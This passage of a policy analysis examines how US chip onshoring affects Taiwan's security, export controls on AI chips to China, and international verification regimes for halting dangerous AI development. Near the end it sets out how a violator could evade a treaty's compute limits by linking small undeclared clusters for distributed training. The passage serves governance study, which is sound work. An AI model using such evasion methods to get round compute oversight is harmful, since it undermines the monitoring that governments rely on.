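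### Does dependence on Taiwan protect the island?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from China. In one version, China will not attack because it would lose chips it needs. In another, the United States will defend Taiwan because America needs the chips. If either is true, onshoring could make a crisis more likely, though less harmful.

In The Bulwark's *The CHIPS Act Is Popular, Bipartisan, and a Bad Idea* (2022), Khatiri argues that subsidising American alternatives to Taiwan's chip factories signals to Beijing that America may not fight for Taiwan, and that countries that depend less on Taiwanese chips will care less about the island. If the new factories succeed, Khatiri adds, they will also take exports from an industry that makes up more than 10 percent of Taiwan's economy, leaving Taiwan less money for defence. If they fall short, Americans may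 believe they are self-sufficient and discover otherwise only after an invasion. Khatiri would rather spend the money on defending Taiwan, for example on 25 more destroyers.

Hsieh, Lin and Shih argued in Project Syndicate in 2024 that the CHIPS Act subsidies are likely to undercut TSMC and leave the whole industry more vulnerable, because they push chipmakers to relocate. They say specialisation has let each company improve at what it does best and has increased capacity throughout the supply chain.

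The Hoover Institution replies that chips matter little to Beijing's decision about whether to use force, so building fabs in America does little to weaken Taiwan's protection. It recommends subsidising a modest amount of new capacity as insurance, and judging the subsidies mainly by how much they reduce the short-term cost of a sudden disruption. It also argues that business ties with Taiwan strengthen deterrence, and that America should decide whether to defend the island on the basis of shared values and regional security. It would consider onshoring a success if access to Taiwanese chips were no longer a significant reason for the United States to go to war.

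So far, the subsidies have not damaged TSMC the way the critics feared. The company's leading-edge fabs in Taiwan are full, and it is building more than twice as many new ones there as abroad. A much larger shift abroad could still do that damage. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, and Taiwan has called moving 40 percent of its capacity "impossible", according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

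There is also reason to doubt that dependence on Taiwan's chips ensures that America would defend the island. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States would "fight and win" if deterrence failed. A year later, he made no such promise and spoke about Taiwan only when asked, according to Strategic Analysis Australia's *What a Taiwan war would mean*. America still got nearly all its AI chips from Taiwan. One official's speeches are weak evidence, though, and Khatiri could answer that the subsidies had already signalled a weaker commitment.

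Export controls may have changed China's reasons for not attacking Taiwan more than subsidies have. Domino Theory notes that TSMC used to make nearly all of China's compute as well as America's. Now that the controls keep the best of those chips from China, it would lose fewer of them by attacking. Lawfare argues that the controls, together with rapid progress in American labs, could lead Chinese leaders to conclude that advanced AI is closer than they thought. TSMC's fabs could then become a target, because destroying them would limit an American lead. But an attack would also badly damage other Chinese industries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

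A simple calculation shows how large the effect on deterrence would have to be to outweigh the insurance. If onshoring preserves a share s of AI chip output and multiplies the chance of a crisis by r, the expected loss of chips falls as long as:

r × (1 − s) < 1

If onshoring preserved 20 percent of chip output, it would reduce the expected loss of chips unless it raised the chance of losing Taiwan by more than a quarter, for example from 2 percent a year to above 2.5 percent. But a war would also kill people and stop other trade, and American fabs would not reduce that harm. If chips account for only half of the total harm, the limit falls to about 2.2 percent. Khatiri's objection is therefore right if onshoring raises the odds of war by even a small amount, and the Hoover Institution's reply holds only if that increase is close to zero.

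## Does making chips at home change where a government can apply compute controls?

The United States can already stop Nvidia from selling an AI chip to China, even if TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and ships it from there. A fab in Arizona adds little to that power. It does more to help the government count chips and decide which buyers get them first, but only for the production steps done in America.

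### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia and AMD are American companies, so American courts can punish them for selling a restricted chip without a licence, wherever TSMC makes it. The government can also restrict the design files they send to Taiwan, because those files are exports of American technology.

A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC is beyond the reach of those courts. The United States controls this kind of sale through the foreign direct product rule, which works in four steps:

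1. TSMC checks whether the chip's performance exceeds the American limits for advanced computing items.
2. It checks whether the chip is a "direct product" of American technology. A chip counts if TSMC used certain American software or technology to make it, or if major equipment in the fab is itself a product of such technology. Leading-edge fabs all use tools from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so nearly every advanced chip counts.
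3. If the chip meets both tests, US export rules apply to it, and TSMC has to look at the destination and the buyer. A company with its headquarters or parent company in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery, according to Holland & Knight (2026).
4. TSMC applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. If it ships without one, the United States can fine it or restrict its access to American tools and software.

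Another version of the rule applies to named companies. In October 2023 the United States listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries then needed a licence to deliver chips they made for any of these entities, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

A designer can also mislead a fab about what a chip is for. US rules therefore presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless the fab or packager shows otherwise. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

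The November rule also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company or a subsidiary of one and the seller meets reporting requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). All these controls apply equally to chips made in Taiwan and Arizona.

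Controls on chips made abroad are harder to enforce without help from allies. American officials cannot inspect a fab in Taiwan without Taiwan's permission, and ASML's scanners leave the Netherlands under Dutch licences. The harshest penalty is hard to use, because cutting TSMC off from American tools would stop production of Nvidia's chips as well. A fine for a single shipment is a more credible threat. The controls therefore work best when TSMC and Taiwan's government want to comply.

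### What a factory at home adds

| Control | Authority today | What onshoring would add |
|---|---|---|
| Deny a foreign sale | Export licences, extended abroad by the foreign direct product rule | Very little |
| Count chips | Exporters' records and compulsory industry surveys | Inspections and factory records, for steps done in America |
| Require a chip feature | Licence conditions, or a new law that binds designers | Checks that the finished chip matches the approved design |
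| Direct allocation | Priority orders to companies in America | Priority orders to the fab itself |
| Halt production | Cutting off tools and parts abroad, no clear general power at home | A way to enforce a halt, if Congress authorised one |

Officials can use factory records to check what the seller reports. If a packaging plant in Arizona receives 42,000 good logic dies for chips that need two each, it should produce 21,000 chips. If the plant scraps 500 and the seller reports 19,000, 1,500 chips are unaccounted for. Officials can ask Nvidia for sales figures today, but they need another company's records to check them. The American records will be incomplete while companies still fly dies from Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging.

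The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president allocate scarce materials and require companies to fill defence orders before others. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it. If the government places a priority order for 50,000 AI chips, Nvidia has to supply them ahead of its other customers. But if Nvidia has none in stock, American law would require a fab in Arizona to move the order up, while TSMC's fabs in Taiwan have no such duty. Even in Arizona, the order would not produce finished chips sooner if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were scarce.

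A government that wants a new feature in AI chips mostly needs power over their designer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, including meters that count a chip's operations. In one proposal, a chip would stop working properly when its licensed allowance ran out. It would contain 10,000 small security blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together would use at most 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

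Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. If work began now, the meters would be common between mid-2032 and late 2034. American factories would not shorten that time much, but they could make the meters more trustworthy, because inspectors could check that a fab had not altered the design and that nobody had copied the secret keys during testing.

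Grants and state shareholdings give a government less control over compute than they appear to. A government can require a company to share production data as a condition of a grant, but it cannot add that condition later without the company's agreement. The conditions also bind only the company that takes the money, which is often the manufacturer rather than the designer that sells the chip. Owning shares does not automatically give a government access to information either, and the US government's stake in Intel came with no board seat or information rights.

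Location matters most for controls that halt production. The United States could try to stop a fab in Taiwan by blocking spare parts and software support, but the fab might run for months on the parts it had in stock. In Arizona, officials could enforce a stop order on the spot, but they would need legal authority. When President Truman seized American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to close a chip fab because of risks from AI could face the same objection.

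### How the H200 went to China

The H200 is an older Nvidia chip, one generation behind Blackwell and two behind Rubin. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow its sale to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* questioned how the government could legally charge the fee.

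The administration responded by having the chips brought into the United States first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, but only for exports from the United States. If Nvidia asks to ship the same chip directly from Taiwan to China, the presumption of denial still applies.

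Once a shipment reaches America, an independent laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. It can do this by testing a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. The exporter must also describe how the Chinese buyer will secure the chips and screen remote users, and must certify that the sale is not for military use.

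The US government charges a 25% Section 232 tariff on certain chips that are not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The government keeps the duty when Nvidia sends the chips on to China, so an H200 worth $27,000 brings in $6,750.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the export rule and the tariff use the same performance thresholds, but the tariff covers a narrower range of chips. The older H100 qualifies for case-by-case export review, but its memory bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes a second is too low for the tariff to apply. Nvidia could therefore send H100s to China through the United States without paying the tariff.

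Under this arrangement, the United States gained the power to test and tax the chips by requiring them to cross its border, so it did not need an American factory. Making the H200 entirely in the United States would have removed the payment, because import duty applies only to imported chips.

Few chips took this route at first. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was also restricting the chips. It approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Placing them in Hong Kong would satisfy both governments,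 since American export rules treat it as part of China. An application to export them to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial.

Nvidia's licensed sales of this chip family to China came to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips and up to $600 million in duty. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping them. China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). BIS did not list a repeal of the January rule among its November changes, so the route appears to remain legally open but unused.

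### Can an exporter certify that a sale takes nothing from American buyers?

Under the January rule, an exporter has to certify that a sale to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States or divert "global foundry capacity" from similar or better chips for American users. The total computing power of a chip model shipped to China may not exceed half of what that model has supplied to American customers.

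Estimates of what that cap allows differ widely. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by a Washington think tank, starts with about 2.1 million H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and assumes that 75 percent went to the United States:

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 = about 787,500 chips

The institute says the rule could permit up to a million chips, while AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* says it could permit as many as 2 million. Both figures are far above what Nvidia shipped.

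The certification could limit sales much more tightly than the cap. For chips already in stock, the Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that sales to China would take chips from American buyers. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and was selling few of them. But Chinese buyers reportedly paid around $27,000 a chip, while online prices in the US were $30,000 to $34,000. If even one American customer wanted the chips at the lower price and could not get them, the institute would count that as diversion.

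Making new H200s, however, takes logic wafers, memory and packaging that Nvidia could use for better chips. In March 2026, while waiting for China's approval, Nvidia reportedly moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin. The institute takes this as direct evidence of a trade-off. CNAS similarly finds it difficult to see how any company could credibly make the certification while all AI chips compete for the same limited capacity.

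The Institute for Progress also estimates what the trade-off costs. An H200 uses six memory stacks and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight of the same type, so 100,000 H200s take the memory of 75,000 B200s. A B200 has a processing score of about 36,000 and an H200 about 15,800:

computing power lost ÷ computing power exported = (0.75 × 36,000) ÷ 15,800 = 1.7

This is a maximum, because it assumes that memory supply is fixed and nothing else limits production. If logic were the limit, the loss would be smaller. An H200 has one large die and a B200 has two, so each H200 would displace half a B200, and the ratio would be about 1.1. Some of the freed capacity might also go to phones or to AI companies outside the United States.

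Nvidia cannot know what TSMC or the memory makers would do with capacity it gave up. The institute therefore advises BIS to question those suppliers directly and to consider whether missing answers should count against a licence. Onshoring would help because officials could compel a fab in Arizona to answer, whereas in Taiwan and South Korea they have to rely on cooperation or commercial pressure. But the certification concerns global capacity, and records from Arizona would cover only part of it.

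Better records would not help if officials chose not to use them. Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### Controls on chips after they leave the factory

A licence says where a chip may go, but officials often can't tell whether it stays there. Location verification could help. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

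maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of reply time allows for at most 150 kilometres of distance. If a chip licensed for Singapore answers a server there within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 900 kilometres from that server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away.

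The location check fails if someone copies the secret key to another machine. It also cannot identify who uses the chip remotely. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. Location checks would not have flagged those chips if they were where the licence said.

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported AI chips and require companies to report suspected diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law when CNAS endorsed it in May. The bill's requirements would apply to exported chips, so they do not depend on building fabs in America.

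CNAS also proposes a list of approved buyers for HBM. Only companies that design AI chips and similar processors need to buy HBM separately from finished chips, so the list could be short. Memory makers would refuse to sell to anyone not on it, so officials would no longer have to identify each new front company a smuggler set up. The list would not cover memory inside finished chips, which would still need its own export controls.

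This proposal depends much more on South Korea than on Indiana. SK hynix's Indiana plant would do about 4 percent of the world's HBM stacking in 2030 under the middle estimate above, so a list that applied only in the United States would miss almost all HBM. The United States could extend the list through the foreign direct product rule, since Korean memory fabs use American tools, but the list would work better if South Korea adopted it too.

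### Who loses leverage when production moves?

Taiwan could lose the most influence, because each fab and packaging line in Arizona reduces American officials' need for Taiwanese cooperation. Taiwan would keep some influence over the American plants, because TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and the Taiwanese government can review the company's large foreign investments.

South Korea could gain leverage over the United States if logic and packaging move to America while DRAM wafers stay in Korea. Memory would then be the largest part of an AI chip that the United States could not make in volume, and Korean officials could ask for more in return for enforcing an HBM buyer list. But Samsung and SK hynix now need annual US licences to supply their memory fabs in China with American equipment, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, so Washington can put pressure on them every year.

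Japan loses little leverage when chip packaging moves from Taiwan to Arizona, because plants in both places need Japanese substrates and glass cloth. After the move, the United States deals with Japan directly instead of through Taiwan.

The Netherlands probably gains a little leverage, because each new leading-edge fab in America will depend on ASML. But ASML makes important parts of its EUV light source in California, so neither country could easily cut the other off.

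Onshoring therefore reduces American dependence on Taiwan much more than on the other three. It doesn't help the United States persuade them to refuse sales to China, and it may make this harder, since a government that has lost factories to American subsidies and tariffs has less reason to enforce American rules that make its remaining companies lose customers.

### Does scarcity raise American leverage?

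CNAS argues that the chip shortage gives the United States more leverage and more reason to direct chips to their most valuable uses. The clearest part of this argument is that chipmakers lose fewer sales to an export ban during a shortage. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, while buyers outside China want 120 and Chinese buyers want 40. If the government blocks sales to China, Nvidia still sells all 100. If buyers outside China wanted only 80, Nvidia would sell 20 fewer chips under the same ban.

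Nvidia's experience in November is consistent with this. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the new remote-access rule could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said overall revenue would not suffer, because customers were waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin. Kress had a reason to reassure investors, but Nvidia does have a backlog.

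The United States has much less leverage over China itself. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, but their government blocked most deliveries to build demand for Chinese chips. The United States could not have won much in negotiations by offering chips that Beijing did not want its companies to buy. Scarcity also raises the price of smuggled chips, which gives smugglers more reason to take risks.

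A shortage also gives leverage to whoever makes the scarcest part. When that part is HBM, South Korean companies benefit most. The United States can forbid SK hynix to sell memory to a Chinese company, but it cannot order SK hynix's Korean fabs to make more for Nvidia.

If subsidised fabs eventually end the shortage, chipmakers will lose more money from each blocked sale and will probably lobby harder against export controls. Exporters will also find it easier to certify that sales to China don't reduce the supply for American buyers. The January rule could then allow more chips to go to China, even though more of the world's production would be in the United States.

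## Is a concentrated chip industry easier to govern, and does industrial policy weaken that?

Some researchers want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development if it becomes too dangerous. For them, the small number of advanced chip factories is an advantage, because inspectors can watch a few factories more easily than many. Subsidies and tariffs that create factories in new places could weaken that advantage. How much they weaken it depends on whether production spreads to new sites, companies or countries, and on which countries.

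### The argument for keeping the industry narrow

Step by step, the argument against industrial policy is:

1. A government that wants to limit AI development has to know where the world's AI chips are.
2. To know that, it has to follow new chips from the factories that make them.
3. It can follow them more reliably when there are few factories, few owners and few host governments.
4. Chip industrial policy increases the number of factories, owners or host governments.
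5. Chip industrial policy therefore makes AI development harder to limit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, has worked out the first three steps in detail. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett assumes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set size and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, where inspectors and devices in the hardware check what the chips are doing. States also track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites, restrict research that would undermine the limits, and let rivals verify all of this. People could still use existing AI systems.

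Barnett builds on MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets numerical thresholds for these rules. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Monitoring would start in the factories that make logic dies and HBM, and continue through packaging, testing and assembly. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output.

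Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread training over many small sites that are hard to find. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, say governments could watch for construction of new chip factories, control chipmaking equipment and materials, cap the number of chips a factory makes, and use satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a closed factory stays closed.

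Barnett rates untracked chip production as a loss of control that is difficult to reverse, the middle category between reversible and almost impossible to reverse. This is probably because a secret fab can keep supplying chips for years, and governments would have to find both the fab and the chips it had already sold. Hidden chips would also make better algorithms more dangerous, since there would be more hardware to run them on. Still, Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already in circulation.

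Barnett calls the narrow supply chain a "governance asset" and wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it. At a minimum, Barnett would have governments send such equipment only to countries likely to accept verification later. The draft treaty would also restrict equipment sales, which would need the agreement of both the United States and China, though members could normally sell chips to one another.

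MIRI admits that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Barnett argues that governments would need much the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development, but the monitoring would matter much less for rules based on legal liability or company reports. Someone who wants only those rules has little reason to worry about how many fabs there are.

Ansari agrees that hardware controls depend on concentrated manufacturing, but warns that this concentration may not last. In Ansari's own judgement, the leverage it provides could fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. The pessimistic case assumes new fabs in countries under export controls and better methods of spreading out training, rather than American or Japanese subsidies. In that case, on-chip meters would come into widespread use too late.

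Export controls can end the concentration they rely on. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls push a rival to develop its own chips faster, while very loose ones let it keep evading them. The most effective controls in the model lie between these extremes.

### Four ways production can spread

| Production spreads among | Example | What changes for inspectors |
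|---|---|---|
| Sites of one company | TSMC's fabs in Phoenix | More buildings, but the same owner |
| Companies | Rapidus in Hokkaido | A new owner with its own records and customers |
| Allied states | Micron's HBM plant in Singapore | Another government has to admit them |
| Rival states | A leading-edge fab in China | They may get no access at all |

TSMC owns all of its Arizona subsidiary, so production there doesn't add another chipmaker. TSMC also runs its six largest fabs in Taiwan through one central control system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, the system makes several fabs work like one, with shared recipes, tool settings and yield data, and TSMC could hardly manage its expansion, including the third Arizona fab, without something like it. Inspectors with access to such a system could compare wafers started, scrapped and shipped at every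 site. But the company could also use it to falsify every site's records in the same way, so inspectors would still need people in the fabs.

A new independent producer such as Rapidus changes more, because it would keep its own records and look for its own customers. A newcomer with an empty fab also has more reason to accept a doubtful order than TSMC, which already has more customers than it can serve.

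The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of market shares, can measure concentration by company or by country. TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips is around 90 percent, which gives an index of 8,100. If TSMC made 30 percent of its output in Arizona, the index by company would stay the same, but the index by country would fall to about 4,700, because Taiwan would have 63 percent of the market and the United States 27 percent. If a new company instead took 10 points of TSMC's share, the index by company would fall to 6,500 (80² + 10²).

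Measured by country, the Arizona fabs spread production a great deal. But the new host is the United States, whose consent any such regime would need anyway, so an agreement with China would not require persuading another government.

An international agreement on AI chips could become harder to enforce if fabs move from Taiwan to the United States, because the United States can refuse inspectors more easily. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement with the agency and the United States. MIRI's draft treaty proposes a similar arrangement for Taiwan's fabs. American officials can inspect a fab in Phoenix more easily than one in Taiwan, but Chinese inspectors would need US permission to enter it.

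The United States has accepted intrusive inspections before. A 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile sites, and inspectors at some factory gates could weigh and x-ray departing vehicles. Chips are harder to check because inspectors can tell little about what a chip can do by looking at it.

### How many plants would inspectors have to watch?

| Step | Sites today | After announced projects | New sites |
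|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic, TSMC | 4 | 6 | Taichung, Kumamoto |
| Leading-edge logic, others | 4 | 7 | Texas, Ohio, Hokkaido |
| HBM wafers and stacking | 9 | 13 | Indiana, Idaho, New York, Singapore |
| Advanced packaging, TSMC | 6 | 7 | Phoenix |
| Advanced packaging, others | 4 | 5 | Peoria |
| **Total** | **27** | **38** | **11** |

A site here means all of one company's plants for one production step in one area. The TSMC figures are based on Tom's Hardware, which places the company's logic sites in Tainan, Hsinchu, Kaohsiung and Phoenix, and its 11 packaging plants in six parts of Taiwan. The other logic sites are assumed to be two Samsung sites in South Korea and two Intel sites in the United States. "Other packaging" means Intel in New Mexico, SPIL in Taiwan, and Amkor in South Korea and Vietnam.

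The memory figure is the roughest. It assumes three sites for each of the three HBM makers, whose fabs also produce ordinary DRAM. The table leaves out China's own plants. The later total is probably a little high, because construction in Kumamoto has stalled, according to Tom's Hardware, and Micron may not use its New York site for HBM.

On these assumptions, the number of sites rises by about 40 percent. The number of companies rises only from seven to eight, with Rapidus added, and the number of host countries from five to six, with Singapore added. Seven of the 11 new sites are in the United States.

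This is a small increase for an inspection agency. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, about 18 times the later total. The number of plants alone would not overwhelm inspectors, although fabs are more complicated than many of those facilities and inspectors would have to keep up with a product that changes every year or two.

The growth looks larger when counted in buildings. TSMC operates about 14 leading-edge logic fabs: eight in Tainan, three in Kaohsiung, two in Hsinchu and one in Phoenix. It will have about 32 if it completes its announced and expected projects. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. If each TSMC fab needed 20 to cover every shift, the total would rise from 280 inspectors to 640, and their cost would still be minor compared with fabs worth $20 billion each.

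Industrial policy accounts for only part of that growth, so inspectors would have many more buildings to monitor even if a government ended all its subsidies. Nine of the 18 extra buildings would be in Phoenix, but eight would be in Taiwan, where AI demand is the main reason to build. TVBS News counts 12 TSMC facilities under construction there. Packaging has also spread within Taiwan. TSMC's 2022 annual report lists packaging plants in Tainan, Longtan, Taichung and Zhunan, and the company has since added one in Chiayi.

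One uncooperative host matters more than several extra plants in cooperative countries. Assume that each site has a 1 percent chance a year of diverting parts without inspectors noticing, independently of the others:

chance of at least one diversion = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of diversion from at least one site is 24 percent with 27 sites and 32 percent with 38. If the original 27 are joined by one site in a country that obstructs inspectors, and that site has a 50 percent chance of diversion, the overall chance rises to 62 percent.

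These figures overstate the danger, because a smuggler needs logic dies, memory and packaging to make an AI chip. Inspectors who fully control one of the three can stop production, even if smugglers obtain the other two. Leading-edge logic is the best candidate because it is the hardest to produce in secret. Inspectors would have to watch 13 sites instead of eight, which is a modest increase as long as the new fabs are in countries that would admit them.

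### Lithography stays concentrated when fabs spread

Leading-edge fabs in Phoenix, Texas and Hokkaido all need EUV scanners from ASML. Lithography would therefore keep the maximum concentration score Akimitsu gives it even if every fab in the world had a different owner. A government that knew the location of every EUV scanner would know about nearly every plant able to make the most advanced chips.

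Scanner records would also give inspectors a limit on what a fab can produce. For example, if a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs 80 percent of the time and has to expose each wafer 20 times, then in a 30-day month it can handle:

150 × 24 × 30 × 0.8 ÷ 20 = 4,320 wafers

A fab with five such scanners could make at most 21,600 wafers a month. If it reported making only 12,000, inspectors could ask how the scanners were used the rest of the time. They could make the same check at a new fab in Ohio or an old one in Tainan.

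ASML's monopoly is therefore a good reason to worry less about new fabs in allied countries. But it gives governments much less control over finished chips, because they can't tell who bought the chips from a scanner's location. Chipmakers can also make some AI chips without EUV, as Chinese fabs do, and scanners already installed keep working after a country withdraws from an agreement.

### Is concentration a safe basis for control?

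A system of chip controls that relies on factories in Taiwan could lose them before the controls are ready. On-chip meters, for example, could take up to eight years to develop and spread. If the chance of losing Taiwan's factories were 2 percent a year, the chance of keeping them for eight years would be 0.98⁸, or about 85 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would be about 66 percent.

Factories in Arizona would solve only part of this problem, because onshoring protects the supply of chips much better than it protects the cooperation that verification needs. Barnett warns that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, and could push both sides to develop more advanced AI for military use. Arizona's fabs would keep making chips in such a war, but only for the American side, and Chinese inspectors would have left.

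Chip production may still be easier to govern if it spreads to more countries before a crisis rather than after one. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, many governments would probably rush to build their own, and some would treat them as military secrets. A fab that opens in peacetime under an inspection agreement is far easier to monitor. Governments could require such an agreement as a condition of a grant, although the United States has not done so for its chip subsidies.

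Concentrated control also gives great power to whoever holds it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, assess a scenario in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. They rate the risks of war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule as high, and only the risk of misuse as low. They prefer an internationally agreed halt, for which they rate the risk of authoritarian rule as medium and the other risks as low.

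Ansari notes that a remote off-switch would give a few chip-producing states leverage that many importing countries would find unacceptable. Established AI companies could also influence the rules to keep out competitors, and oppressive officials could misuse chip registries.

MIRI's draft treaty argues in reply that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence if there is no agreement. It proposes safeguards such as shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency. This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it defends control shared among states and doesn't support control by a single state.

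Moving most chip production to the United States would make it harder for the United States and China to share control. Under the draft treaty, both countries could veto decisions. China's veto would give it less influence if all the factories were in the United States, because the United States could leave the agreement and keep making chips. The treaty would allow limits on annual chip production so that no member could expand production quickly after leaving. A government that had just spent billions on new factories would be reluctant to accept such limits.

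The trade-off between resilience and governability is mildest when one company builds in several allied countries. TSMC's Phoenix fabs reduce the damage from an earthquake in Taiwan without adding a company or a government that could refuse to cooperate. They protect less against a failure at TSMC itself. For example, a control system shared across its fabs would help inspectors but might also spread a faulty recipe to several sites. A separate company such as Rapidus protects better against such a failure but adds another owner to monitor. Sending equipment to a state that rejects inspections gives up the most control, and most of the extra security of supply goes to that state.

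### Better algorithms and scattered training

The amount of computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year. Barnett cites estimates of the annual reduction that range from threefold to 60-fold. If a reduction by a factor f continues, the time until a training run needs only 1/k of today's computing power is:

years = log k ÷ log f

| Change in what a model of the same ability needs | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
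|---|---|---|
| From 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| From 100,000 chips to 16, over the same training time | 8.0 years | 2.1 years |

At the slower rate, the number of operations needed to train a given model would fall from 10²⁶ today to the draft treaty's legal limit, or close to it, by the time TSMC's fifth Arizona fab begins volume production, probably in 2030 or 2031. At the faster rate, 16 chips would be enough to train the same model long before then. In both cases, governments lose leverage even if nobody builds a fab outside Taiwan.

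MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on more efficient training, better chip fabrication and more efficient AI chips. Industrial policy that funds such research conflicts with the treaty much more directly than a new fab does. Several of the US Commerce Department's July 2026 letters of intent, for example, would pay for research of this kind.

Developers are also learning to train models on computers that are far apart. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up.

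Under MIRI's draft treaty, a violator might need only 128 H100 chips, worth about $4 million at 2025 prices, to exceed the 10²⁴-operation limit within 100 days. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they could perform about 1.4 × 10²³ in 100 days. Eight such clusters would together exceed the limit, if slow connections between them wasted little of their computing power. Linking them for training would break the treaty, but each cluster on its own would be small enough to go undeclared. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take roughly 730 clusters, which would be much harder to hide.

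This would not require diverting chips from a new factory, because 128 chips are a negligible fraction of the millions already in use. Barnett's suggested responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on their size, and having internet providers help spot suspicious traffic. Barnett also wants small customers to rent computing power in large data centres instead of buying chips. Governments would need these measures even if TSMC had not built a fab in Arizona.

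## Do China's state chip funds undo the effect of export controls?

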